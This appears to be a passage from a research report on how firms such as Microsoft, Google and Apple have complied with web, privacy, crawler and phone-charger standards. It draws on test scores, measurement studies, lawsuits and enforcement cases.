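Authors write web pages mainly in HTML, which describes the content, and CSS (Cascading Style Sheets), which sets the layout, colours and fonts. The W3C published the first version of CSS in December 1996. Microsoft had shipped some CSS features four months earlier.

Internet Explorer 5 and 5.5 for Windows calculated the width of boxes incorrectly. Suppose a designer specified a box 200 pixels wide, with 20 pixels of padding and a 5-pixel border on each side. Under the CSS standard, the 200 pixels cover only the content, so the whole box is 250 pixels wide. Internet Explorer fit the content, padding and border into 200. Designers had to write separate instructions for Microsoft's browser or accept a broken layout.

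Internet Explorer 6, released in August 2001, corrected this for pages that declared they followed the standard. By December 2001, five years after the first CSS specification was published, the browser supported nearly all of it. A few features, such as backgrounds that stay fixed while the page scrolls, still worked only in some places, so the verdict is partial compliance, just short of full. Microsoft also complied in part with HTML 4, published in December 1997. Version 6 did not, for example, add the quotation marks that HTML 4 asked browsers to put around short quotations.

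The gap was much wider for the second version of CSS, published in May 1998. In May 2003 Internet Explorer still did not support minimum and maximum widths, or elements that stay fixed on the screen. Mozilla's browser supported far more of the standard by then. Microsoft had again complied in part, but some of the gap was due to the standard itself. No browser implemented all of it, and the W3C later cut features that nobody had built.

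Microsoft had little reason to hurry after beating its main rival, Netscape, and it released no major new version of Internet Explorer between August 2001 and October 2006.

Microsoft treated Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, more aggressively. A Java program runs inside a "virtual machine", so the same program can run on Windows, a Mac or any other system that has one. Such programs gave people less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft licensed Java in 1996, then shipped a version with its own method for calling Windows features. Programs that used this method ran only on Microsoft's virtual machine, which could not run programs that used Sun's method.

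The judge in the US government's antitrust case concluded that Microsoft had intended this, and the 1999 *Findings of Fact* devote a subsection to how Microsoft's version of Java undermined portability. The US Department of Justice had cited an internal Microsoft planning memo with the aim "Kill cross-platform Java by grow the polluted Java market." In a passage quoted in eWeek's *Microsofts Collateral Damage*, the appeals court agreed that Microsoft meant to deceive Java developers. But it did not hold that incompatibility was illegal in itself, and it accepted the greater speed of Microsoft's virtual machine as a legitimate advantage over Sun's.

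Microsoft refused to support Sun's method until a court ordered it to in November 1998. It then added support within a few weeks, so technical difficulty explains very little of the delay. Microsoft's version of Java counts as a fork, but Java belonged to Sun and was not a consensus standard, so the case should be left out of any count of how often firms follow such standards.

### The WHATWG split

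In January 2000 the W3C published XHTML 1.0, a stricter language intended to replace HTML. Browsers display an HTML page as best they can even if the author made mistakes, but the XHTML rules required them to stop at the first error. Five years later Internet Explorer still could not display pages sent in the strict form, and offered to download them instead. Microsoft did not support that form until 2011.

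The W3C was by then drafting XHTML 2, which would not have been compatible with existing pages. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, while keeping it compatible with existing pages and browsers. Participants rejected the proposal by 14 votes to 8. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and began writing their own specification.

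None of the WHATWG's three founders, Apple, Mozilla and Opera, was dominant in 2004, and Microsoft did not join them. But they controlled working browsers, and no major browser supported XHTML 2. In 2007 the W3C adopted the WHATWG's text as the starting point for a new version of HTML, and in 2009 it announced that it would stop work on XHTML 2. The two bodies then published competing editions of HTML for several years. Under an agreement of May 2019, the WHATWG maintains the only current version, which it updates continuously, and the W3C reviews and endorses snapshots. By then, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla made up the WHATWG's steering group.

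This report gives no verdict on the split, because XHTML 2 was never published as a standard and the breakaway browser makers were small. The split does support Nottingham's claim that implementers hold the power over internet standards. The breakaway browser makers also had a good technical case, since millions of existing pages contained errors that would have produced blank screens or error messages under XHTML's rules.

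### Protocols that Google tested on its own traffic

Google has forked standards differently, by building a replacement, measuring it on its own services and then offering it to a standards body. Millions of people used Chrome to reach Google's search engine, and later YouTube, so Google controlled both ends of the connection and could change the protocol between them without asking anyone.

Google's first target was HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages. Under version 1.1, responses on a connection arrived one at a time, so browsers opened several connections at once. In November 2009 Google announced SPDY, which carried many requests together over one connection and compressed the repetitive information attached to each. By early 2011 Chrome was using SPDY for nearly all of Google's services. SPDY was a fork because it competed with an agreed standard, but it was a mild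 one because Chrome still used HTTP 1.1 with every site that had not adopted SPDY.

Other companies, including Twitter and Mozilla, began to support SPDY. When the IETF asked for proposals for a new version of HTTP in 2012, Microsoft submitted a competing design, but the working group chose SPDY as its starting point. Researchers had shown that attackers could exploit SPDY's compression to steal login cookies, so the group designed a safer compression method. The IETF published HTTP/2 in May 2015, and Google removed SPDY from Chrome a year later.

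After a dispute over whether HTTP/2 should require encryption, the IETF decided that the standard would allow unencrypted connections. Chrome and Firefox implemented only encrypted ones, so anyone who wanted to run a public website over HTTP/2 had to encrypt it.

QUIC replaced TCP, the older protocol that HTTP/2 still depended on. TCP is very slow to change because operating systems implement it and network equipment inspects it. Google put QUIC in its browser and its own servers, where it could release a new version every few weeks. In a typical test, Google's servers would have told Chrome that QUIC was available, and Chrome would have tried it for a randomly chosen share of users while keeping the rest on TCP as a control group. If a network blocked QUIC, Chrome would have gone back to TCP, and the user would have noticed little. Engineers would then have compared the two groups, changed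 the protocol and tried again.

By 2015 about half of the requests from Chrome to Google's servers used QUIC. In 2017 Google's engineers reported that on desktop computers QUIC had cut delays in search results by 8 per cent and pauses in YouTube videos by 18 per cent. On phones they reported cuts of about 4 per cent and 15 per cent. Few firms could have produced such evidence for a rival design. Google also had the kind of head start that produces the winner's bonus in Farrell and Simcoe's game.

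The IETF set up a working group in 2016 and published its version of QUIC in May 2021. The group replaced Google's encryption with the standard TLS 1.3 and separated the general protocol from the part that carries web pages. These changes made the standard incompatible with what Google had deployed, but Google still moved Chrome and its servers to the IETF's version and retired its own. A possible reason, based on Farrell and Simcoe's model, is that Google had already gotten most of what it wanted from the design, and a common version would extend those benefits to everyone else's sites.

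### Standards that their sponsors dropped

Helping to write a standard does not commit a firm to shipping it. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token that proves who they are, and a thief who copies the token can often get into the account. Engineers from Microsoft and Google led the writing of Token Binding, a standard designed to make stolen tokens useless by tying each one to a secret key that stayed on the user's device.

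The first Token Binding draft appeared in October 2014. Huitema, whose random sample of RFCs included two of the Token Binding documents, says that one was first presented to two existing working groups before the IETF's area directors decided that it needed a new group. The IETF published both documents in October 2018. Huitema adds that some implementers had lost interest, perhaps partly because of the delays, although there were signs that several development projects had adopted the main protocol. Chrome's developers, who had offered Token Binding only as an experiment, removed it that autumn. Chrome still did not support it by October 2023, so the verdict is that Google ignored the standard. In 2024 Google proposed a new design for the same problem.

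JPEG XL, an image format that ISO and the IEC published in 2022, may have a different outcome. Google's researchers helped to create it, but Chrome's developers removed experimental support for it within a year, citing too little interest. Apple added it to Safari in 2023. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) reports that Mozilla asked the Google researchers for a decoder written in Rust, a language that prevents many security bugs, and that both Firefox and Chrome are now experimenting with it. The format's five-year result will not be known until 2027.

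| Firm and standard | Published | Judged | Verdict | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first CSS specification | Dec 1996 | Dec 2001 | Complies in part | Closed most gaps in 2006 |
| Microsoft, HTML 4 | Dec 1997 | Dec 2002 | Complies in part | Closed most gaps by 2009 |
| Microsoft, second CSS specification | May 1998 | May 2003 | Complies in part | Supported the corrected edition in 2009 |
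| Microsoft, XHTML 1.0 in its strict form | Jan 2000 | Jan 2005 | Ignores | Supported it in 2011 |
| Google, HTTP/2 | May 2015 | May 2020 | Complies | Had removed SPDY in 2016 |
| Google, Token Binding | Oct 2018 | Oct 2023 | Ignores | Proposed a replacement in 2024 |
| Google, QUIC | May 2021 | May 2026 | Complies | Had retired its own version |

Google's two clear successes began as its own designs, so they are weak evidence that it follows standards that others propose. The table also over-represents famous disputes. A fairer picture requires checking many features at once, including routine ones.

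### How the shared tests work

Browser makers now test conformance with web-platform-tests, a public collection of small test pages. A test might load a box with a given width and padding and check that the browser gives it the right size. The project began in 2010. Sender (2024), in *WPT*, counted 56,552 tests containing 1.8 million smaller checks.

Since 2021 the browser makers have also picked a set of features each year and scored every browser on tests of those features. The project, now called Interop, includes Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a consultancy that works on browser engines. For 2026 the group received more than 150 proposals and chose 20 equally weighted focus areas covering 33 of them.

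Each browser gets its own score, but the share of tests that all of them pass is more useful. Kardell uses a hypothetical set of four tests to show how individual scores can mislead. Chrome passes the first and second, Firefox the second and third, and Safari the third and fourth. Each browser scores 50 per cent, yet developers can't rely on any of the tested features in all three.

| Percentage of tests passed | Chrome | Edge | Firefox | Safari | All four at once |
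|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 80 | about 80 | 46 | 43 | 25 to 29 |
| End of 2025, main releases | 99 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| End of 2025, preview versions | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| 3 September 2026, preview versions | 98 | 98 | 96 | 92 | not reported |

Mozilla reports that the score for all four browsers rose from 25 to 95, while WebKit's *Interop 2025* reports a rise from 29 to 97. WebKit's figures are for preview versions, which developers use to try features before release, and Mozilla's appear to be for the versions that ordinary people use. Safari has the lowest of the latest scores, at 92, according to web.dev's *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027*. Apple started the year without four features that made up a fifth of the total, according to WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026*, so Safari's score shows that it had already closed much of that gap.

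Earlier rounds also ended well above where they started. In the first, which covered five areas of CSS, every browser began at around 65 to 70 per cent and finished above 90 (Igalia, 2021). The combined score for released browsers ended the first three rounds at 83 to 87 per cent, and the 2024 round at 95, according to WebKit's *The success of Interop 2024!* Older features also improved. The browsers agreed on less than 80 per cent of the tests for URLs (web addresses) in early 2024, and on 94.5 per cent by the end of the year.

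If Interop 2025 counts as one agreed package due by December 2025, Google complied, and so did Apple, which is dominant on the iPhone. Counting its 19 focus areas separately would make results from this one project far outnumber the older cases.

These scores are much higher than a browser's compliance with web standards in general. The group accepts only features with a stable specification, good tests and no outstanding objection from a browser maker, so the features that firms refuse are never counted. The starting scores are unusually low because the group looks for features that some browsers lack. Microsoft (2026) has complained of "behind-closed-doors blockers" in the selection, and it runs a separate dashboard for features that developers want but the group has left out.

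Browsers can also score well on the tests and still behave inconsistently, as Mozilla found in two of the 2025 areas. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the specification because they were based on what one browser did. A firm that ships a feature first can therefore influence the test as well as the standard. Microsoft notes that many of the 2025 features appeared in Chromium before they became standards, which helps explain why Chrome and Edge began that year so far ahead.

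Google's Chrome leads on some web features and trails on others. When the 2026 round began, Firefox and Safari passed all the tests for a CSS function that picks a readable text colour, while Chrome and Edge lagged, according to Bytes' *Interop 2026 browser scoreboard* (2026). On tests of a more flexible way to read values from a page's HTML, Chrome and Edge passed about 94 per cent, and Firefox and Safari about 11 per cent.

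### Published objections

Browser makers also publish their positions on proposals. Mozilla labels proposals as positive, neutral or negative, and Apple's WebKit team uses support, neutral or oppose. Google expects its engineers to ask for both views before shipping a feature in Chrome, but they can ship it even if one of them objects.

In 2020, for example, Apple said it had declined to implement 16 features that it considered a privacy risk because websites could use them to identify and track people. They included two that Chrome supports, which let web pages communicate with Bluetooth and USB devices. More recently, browser makers have disagreed about the Prompt API, which lets a web page send requests to a language model built into the browser. Syntax's podcast episode *Who Decides What Ships on the Web?* (2026), with a Mozilla engineer, covers the dispute.

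The share of proposals that Apple or Mozilla opposes would be a poor measure of compliance. Many proposals are drafts from a single company, so opposing them breaks no agreement. Engineers are also more likely to seek a formal opinion on a contentious feature than on a routine one, which inflates the share. Apple or Mozilla may also object to protect users. If Chrome ships a feature that both companies oppose, Google is the firm departing from consensus.

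### Why conformance improved

Shared tests made differences between browsers easy to find. According to W3C's *The web-platform-tests Project*, in 2017 Chromium's developers made web-platform-tests their main shared suite, and the WHATWG began to write tests alongside its specifications. Chromium's developers import tests from the collection and contribute their own. In 2018 a Google engineer, Philip Jägenstedt, sent each browser team a list of the tests that only its browser failed. His *web-platform-tests that fail only in Chrome (from wpt.fyi data)* (2018) explains that these failures are especially worth fixing, because one team can remove the problem for everyone without negotiating with the others.

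Accessibility shows how much conformance depends on having tests. Before 2023, few shared tests covered the information that browsers pass to screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. A team led by Apple's accessibility engineers wrote almost 1,500 tests over two years. The group included more than 1,000 of them in the 2024 round, and by the end of the year every preview browser passed all but two.

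Public scores added pressure. Internet Explorer 8 scored 20 out of 100 on Acid3, a widely publicised test from 2008, and version 9 scored 95. Firms care about getting such numbers right. Kinlan, who led Chrome's work with outside developers, publicly apologised to the Safari team after misstating its score at a Google event. How much of the progress the scores caused is unclear, because nobody has compared the chosen features with similar ones left out. Browser makers might have built some of them anyway, and work on the chosen features takes time away from others.

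Competition mattered earlier, when Firefox 1.0 came out in November 2004 and Microsoft resumed major releases of Internet Explorer two years later. Internet Explorer's share of users had fallen to about two thirds by early 2009, when version 8 arrived with nearly complete support for the corrected CSS standard. This fits the prediction that long stalls end when incentives change, since developers' complaints counted for more once users could switch browsers.

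Regulators' influence is harder to trace. In December 2007 Opera asked the European Commission to make Microsoft follow web standards. Three months later Microsoft dropped a plan to have Internet Explorer 8 display pages in its old, non-standard way by default, and its chief lawyer said this removed a possible legal issue. The Commission's 2009 settlement gave users a choice of browsers and did not cover standards. Safari's scores climbed while European and British authorities examined Apple's rule that every iPhone browser must use WebKit, but the timing alone cannot show that the scrutiny caused the improvement.

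Scores have converged partly because there are fewer engines. Opera dropped its own engine for Chromium in 2013, and Microsoft did the same with Edge in 2020. Edge and Chrome now get almost the same scores because they share most of their code, so Edge's 98 per cent is hardly independent evidence that Microsoft has learned to follow standards.

Browser tests work because the behaviour they check happens on the tester's own computer. Anyone can load a page and see whether a box has the right width. A privacy signal such as Do Not Track is harder to test, because a browser can send it correctly and the company receiving it can still ignore it on its own servers.

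## Privacy and crawling signals: what measurement of live systems found

Browsers and websites can exchange machine-readable messages about what may happen to a visitor's data. Websites can also post instructions for the automated programs that copy their pages. Both kinds of message are conduct standards. Researchers can test how sites respond to a privacy signal by visiting thousands of them with the signal on and then off, and comparing the responses.

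### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website asks a browser to store and send back on later visits. Shops use cookies to remember what is in a basket. A third-party cookie comes from another company whose content appears on the page. If one advertising company supplies ads to a newspaper and a shoe shop, it can read its cookie on both sites and learn that the same person visited both.

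The IETF published its first cookie standard, RFC 2109, in February 1997. It required browsers to refuse third-party cookies unless the user had chosen otherwise. One of its two authors worked at Netscape, which had invented cookies. Netscape and Microsoft made nearly all the browsers in use, and both went on accepting third-party cookies by default. Advertising networks, which depended on these cookies, objected to the rule. The IETF kept it in a revision in October 2000, then dropped it in 2011 and left the decision to browser makers.

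In February 2002, Microsoft was partly compliant. Six months earlier, Internet Explorer 6 had begun blocking third-party cookies that arrived without an acceptable privacy policy.

Browser makers' later choices depended largely on how they earned their money. Apple, which sells little web advertising, restricted third-party cookies in Safari from the start and blocked them completely in 2020. Google promised that year to remove them from Chrome within two years, postponed the change several times and dropped the plan in 2024. Google's advertising business was one obstacle, and another was Britain's competition authority, which had intervened because rival advertising companies also relied on the cookies.

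### P3P and the policies that meant nothing

Internet Explorer 6 checked for privacy policies that followed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a 2002 W3C standard for describing a site's privacy practices in machine-readable form. A site could also send a "compact policy" with its cookies, a string of short codes such as TAI, which stands for tailoring pages to the visitor. By default, the browser rejected third-party cookies that had no compact policy, or whose policy listed the collection of identifiable data without offering a choice.

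Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and used software to check them for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34 per cent. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had compact policies and 21 of those had errors. Some companies used one faulty policy across many sites, and counting each domain name once lowers the rate to 24 per cent. But the software could not detect a well-formed policy that was untrue, so the real failure rate was probably higher. About 79 per cent of the sites also lacked the full policy that the standard required.

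Many errors were typing mistakes, but others got cookies past the browser. P3P relied on sites to declare their practices. If a policy contained no code for a practice, Internet Explorer assumed that the site did not engage in it, and it ignored any code it did not recognise. It therefore accepted cookies from sites whose policies contained only meaningless codes, though it might have rejected them if the policies had been accurate. Leon and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the invalid policies left cookies unblocked, and that thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that others had recommended as a workaround.

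Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* names YouTube and Facebook among the sites that sent only undefined codes. Google's text began "This is not a P3P policy!", a message for human readers that browsers would skip. After Microsoft complained publicly in 2012, Google replied that nobody could comply with P3P and still offer modern features, such as buttons for signing in to other sites. It added that Microsoft's support pages had recommended an invalid policy. Facebook said that the W3C had stopped work on P3P years earlier and that the standard no longer suited the web.

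Both companies were right that P3P was out of date, but they could have sent no policy at all. The nonsense text they sent instead got their cookies accepted.

As a browser maker, Microsoft partially complied with the standard as of April 2007. Internet Explorer applied the rules as written, but any site could defeat the protection. The browser later offered a stricter check, but users had to turn it on. Google and Facebook get no verdict because the evidence about them comes from after 2007, though sending an empty signal would count as ignoring the standard.

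### Do Not Track

Complying with Do Not Track required much less of websites. A browser sent the digit 1 with each request to show that the user did not want to be tracked. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, notes that every major browser adopted it.

In February 2012 the White House announced that companies delivering almost 90 per cent of behavioural advertising, including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL, had agreed to respect Do Not Track, a browser signal that a user does not want to be tracked. Their trade association, the Digital Advertising Alliance, expected to have a system working within nine months. Then Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers had expected few people to switch it on, and now they faced losing data on a large share of users. The association said its members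 did not have to honour a signal that users had not chosen.

The W3C brought advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates together to write the Do Not Track standard. They could not agree on what counted as tracking, which uses of data should remain acceptable, or whether a browser's default setting reflected the user's preference. The Digital Advertising Alliance left in 2013. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019 and published its text as a note, because too few companies had deployed the system and there was no sign that more would.

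Yahoo honoured the Do Not Track signal for about two years and Twitter for about five, but few other large services ever did. Google's services did not respond to it, though Chrome could send it. Microsoft's services did not respond either, even though Microsoft had turned the signal on for its browser's users. Microsoft said there was no common understanding of what the signal meant.

Google and Microsoft had both stalled by November 2012, the end of the nine-month target and therefore the date for judging them. Neither complied later. These verdicts are weaker than most because the companies had promised to follow an unfinished rule.

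California law requires sites that track visitors to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track, so a site can comply by stating that it does not respond. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) showed that Chrome still offered a Do Not Track setting in July 2026.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in almost the same way. The browser sends a 1 with each request, and scripts on the page can also read the setting. But GPC has legal force in California. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to stop covered businesses from selling or sharing their personal data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request to stop.

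Researchers usually test compliance by visiting a site with Global Privacy Control (GPC) on and checking whether its "privacy string" changes to "opted out". This string is a short code that records a visitor's choice so that advertisers can read it. A team led by Zimmeck ran this test in 2022 for *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated it three times on a larger set of sites in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, tested popular sites from California addresses.

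| Date of test | Sites counted | Recorded the opt-out | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 464 | 12% | Zimmeck's team |
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% | Hausladen and colleagues |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 43% | Hausladen and colleagues |
| April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% | Hausladen and colleagues |
| August 2025, older string | 1,310 | 47% | Aziz and Wilson |
| August 2025, newer string | 1,092 | 47% | Aziz and Wilson |

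Compliance rose sharply after 2022 and then changed little. The size of the early rise is uncertain because the studies chose their sites differently. Compliance with the newer string rose much more, from 15 per cent in April 2024 to 47 per cent in August 2025, as sites switched to it from the older one.

These percentages overstate compliance across the web because they leave out sites with no privacy string. Hausladen and colleagues found a string on about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data. If 45 per cent of that third complied, only about 15 per cent of all such sites visibly recorded the opt-out. Some of the others may have complied in other ways, such as by not loading advertisers' code.

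Sites have been quicker to change their privacy policies. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) reports that the number of policies in its sample mentioning GPC or similar signals rose from 257 to 1,350 in the year to November 2023.

### What reaches the advertisers

A correct string protects visitors only if advertisers receive it. In traffic from sites that used the strings, Aziz and Wilson found that 83 per cent of advertisers never received one. They also compared each site with and without an opt-out. Between 54 and 60 per cent of sites, depending on the method, loaded fewer advertising resources after an opt-out, but only 5 to 7 per cent stopped loading tracking pixels, which are invisible images used to follow visitors.

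Continued loading does not prove that anyone broke the law. A site may still send data to a "service provider" that has agreed not to sell it or use it for its own business, and these contracts are private. California law also doesn't ban cookies themselves.

The same difficulty applies to the most direct evidence on the largest firms. In March 2026 webXray, a privacy auditing company, visited 7,634 popular sites from a Californian address, once with GPC on and once with it off. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*, 55 per cent of the sites set advertising cookies despite the signal. webXray also found that for every 100 advertising cookies Google set with GPC off, it set 86 with GPC on. The equivalent figures were 69 for Meta and 50 for Microsoft.

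WebXray also found that the tracking code Meta gives to websites does not check for GPC. Adding two lines would stop the code from loading when the signal is on, so technical difficulty is a weak justification for omitting the check.

All three companies disputed the findings. Google said that webXray misunderstood its products and that it honours opt-outs as the law requires. Microsoft said that some of its cookies are necessary for operations. Meta called the audit a marketing ploy and said that GPC restricts only certain uses of data and that website operators can override it. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray has a commercial interest, because it sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations. WebXray's founder used to lead Google's work on cookie compliance, so he has relevant expertise but may also have a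 grievance.

The audit is good evidence that these companies' cookies changed much less than a user would expect, but weaker evidence that the companies broke the law. This report gives no verdicts on GPC yet, because the W3C's specification is too recent for the five-year test.

### Fines in California

California brought its first GPC case in August 2022, against the cosmetics chain Sephora, which paid $1.2 million. Zimmeck and colleagues list four more: Healthline ($1.55 million), Tractor Supply ($1.35 million), Disney ($2.75 million) and PlayOn Sports ($1.1 million). In November 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, added two. It settled for $910,986 with the vehicle maker Polaris, whose "Decline All" button still set off a Meta tracking pixel (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026). It also fined Hertz $1.55 million and required the company to test its opt-outs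 every quarter (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026).

These fines are large but rare. WebXray found 4,170 sites that set advertising cookies despite the GPC signal, and at least four GPC cases ended in fines in 2026, averaging about $1.6 million. If all 4,170 sites were breaking the law and equally likely to be caught, each would face roughly a one in 1,000 chance of a fine in a year, or an average cost of about $1,500. A popular site could easily earn more than that from targeted advertising. Famous brands face a much higher risk, and settlements add the cost of audits and testing. Even so, the low average cost helps explain why compliance stayed below half while the number of cases grew.

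In all seven cases, the state pursued the businesses whose sites sent the data, although many of those businesses relied on code from the same few suppliers. None of the cases was against Google, Meta or Microsoft as a supplier of advertising technology. Hausladen and colleagues advise regulators to concentrate on big publishers, which tend to use the same privacy strings on all their sites.

### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

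Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically, for example to build a search index or collect text for training AI models. Since 1994, website owners have posted a file called robots.txt listing which crawlers may visit which pages. The IETF published these rules as RFC 9309 in September 2022. A crawler should fetch the file, find the instructions for its name, and stay away from pages they forbid. According to the RFC, the rules do not control access, so a crawler that ignores them can still copy the pages.

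Earlier research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose rapidly during 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI's crawlers were restricted more often than those of other developers. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt. They studied 130 bots that identified themselves, using 40 days of records from 36 websites run by their university. They posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, for two weeks each.

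Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Those that collect data for search engine optimisation, a service sold to website owners, complied most. Search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data collectors fell in between. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked robots.txt.

A smaller test that Kim and colleagues describe was more favourable to AI companies. Seven AI bots visited the test site. Six belonged to operators that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six bots obeyed it. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file. Its operator, TikTok's owner ByteDance, had made no such promise.

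Both results could be right, because large AI companies may keep their promises for their main crawlers while many other bots, including some that falsely use a well-known name, do not comply. Kim and colleagues could count only bots that identified themselves, and OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot made fewer than 2,000 of the 761,956 visits in their data, too few to rank operators with confidence.

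Operators also disagree about which of their programs the standard covers. When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a page, a program fetches that page immediately. By the end of 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity all reserved the right to ignore robots.txt for at least some such requests, on the grounds that a person had asked for the page. Anthropic said its equivalent program obeyed the file. The companies that reserved this right have some basis for it, since RFC 9309 addresses automatic clients, but a publisher loses the same visit whether software or a reader started the request.

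In August 2025, Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, made a more serious accusation against Perplexity. It had set up new sites that barred all crawlers, and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. Cloudflare said that when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, the company used one disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT's crawler stopped crawling in the same test. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's and had misunderstood how AI assistants work.

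The IETF started an AI Preferences group in January 2025 to let publishers state what others may do with their content after copying it, such as training a model. The existing robots.txt file controls only whether a crawler may fetch a page. The group aimed to finish by August 2025 but still had no agreed vocabulary at the end of that year. Participants disagreed about how to separate search from AI when search engines use AI. Without waiting for the group, Cloudflare created its own line for robots.txt, with separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training, and announced that it would add the line to files it manages for customers.

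RFC 9309 reaches its five-year date in September 2027, so this report does not yet judge any operator's compliance with it. By then, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may have changed operators' incentives to comply, because its signatories commit to following the RFC.

### Law, visibility and cost

| Standard | Legal force | What outsiders can check | Observance |
|---|---|---|---|
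| Third-party cookie rule | None | The browser's default setting | Leading browsers did not follow it in full |
| P3P | Regulators could treat a false policy as deception | Errors in the code, but not whether a policy is true | Errors on 34% of sites with compact policies |
| Do Not Track | Sites in California must disclose their response | Little beyond what sites disclose | A few large services, mostly for a few years |
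| Global Privacy Control | Binding on covered businesses in California | Privacy strings, cookies and some traffic | 43 to 47% of sites with strings since late 2023 |
| Robots.txt | Generally none | Visits by bots that give their real names | Mixed, and lower for stricter rules |

Public visibility alone did little to change these practices. Anyone could see that browsers accepted third-party cookies or read a nonsense P3P policy. Data protection regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that P3P policies were legally binding, but Leon and colleagues found that the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against any machine-readable policy by 2010.

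Do Not Track and GPC offer a closer comparison, because they are nearly the same signal with different legal backing. Far more sites respond to GPC, and the law is the most likely reason. The comparison is imperfect because GPC covers only the sale and sharing of data, not all tracking, and it arrived after sites had installed software to manage consent.

The law also depends on people having a working way to opt out. The same Californian right applies to phone apps, but in *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android*, researchers concluded that people had no effective way to use it there. After they sent GPC signals and turned off apps' access to the phone's advertising identifier, 338 apps still had users marked as opted in with one advertising network, and 26 had them marked as opted out.

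Several AI companies obeyed robots.txt without a general legal duty to do so, so the legal explanation does not fit this case. Website owners can check their own visitor records, block a crawler and publish what they find, so companies that disobey risk losing access and damaging their reputation. The burden of complying also matters. Bots complied most when the rules required little of them, and some operators exempted requests from their own users, where obeying would make their products visibly worse.

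California is making the legal duty more specific. The proposed rules in CalPrivacy (2026), open for comment until 20 January 2027, would name GPC and require businesses to honour a signal before they load tracking technology used to sell or share data. From January 2027 a separate law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal, a measure that technology businesses opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Adds Browser Privacy Opt-Out Mandate* (2025). The duty on browsers should be easier to enforce than the one on websites, because only a few companies make browsers and anyone can check whether the setting is there.

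## Phone connectors: a voluntary agreement, then a law

A charging port is even easier to check than a browser setting, because a cable either fits or it doesn't. European officials have tried twice to get phone makers to use the same port, through a voluntary agreement in 2009 and a law in 2022. The aim and the main firms stayed much the same, so comparing the two periods helps show what the law added. Apple matters most in this comparison because, although it had only about a fifth of European smartphone sales, no single charger could work for everyone without its participation.

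### The 2009 memorandum

Before 2009, phone makers sold more than 30 types of charger, most of which worked only with particular phones. In June 2009, at the European Commission's request, the largest makers signed a Memorandum of Understanding in which they agreed that, from 2011, new phones that could exchange data with a computer would work with a common charger with a Micro-USB plug. European standards bodies published the technical standards for the charger at the end of 2010.

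Fourteen companies signed the agreement, according to the *FAQs* (2014) from DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association. They included Apple, Huawei, LG, Motorola, Nokia, Samsung and Sony Ericsson, as well as chipmakers such as Qualcomm.

Several of them already planned to use Micro-USB. The Register's *EU plays catch up on mobile single charger standard* pointed out that the Chinese government called for it in 2006 and a group of mobile networks endorsed it in 2007. Nokia, Samsung, Motorola, LG and Sony Ericsson had announced their own agreement some months before the Commission's. Apple was the most important new participant, and it joined on easy terms.

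Clause 4.2.1 let a maker keep its own socket and still comply if it made an adaptor available. Apple therefore controlled the adaptor between its system and everyone else's, including the price. The European Commission's *Briefing Note* for a November 2012 meeting with Apple says the memorandum allowed adaptors "in particular in order to accommodate Apple".

### An adaptor for 20 euros

iPhones had a wide connector of Apple's own design until September 2012, when the iPhone 5 introduced Lightning, a small plug that worked either way up. Only Apple's devices had Lightning ports. The owner of an iPhone 5 who wanted to use a Micro-USB charger needed an adaptor, which cost about 20 euros and did not come with the phone.

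Consumers and members of the European Parliament complained that Apple was ignoring the memorandum. Commission officials replied that Apple complied because its phones could charge through an adaptor, and that they could not intervene in a company's prices. The European Commission (2012) repeated this in a letter to a British member of the Parliament. The Commission had no evidence of a breach, and the memorandum set no commercial terms for adaptors.

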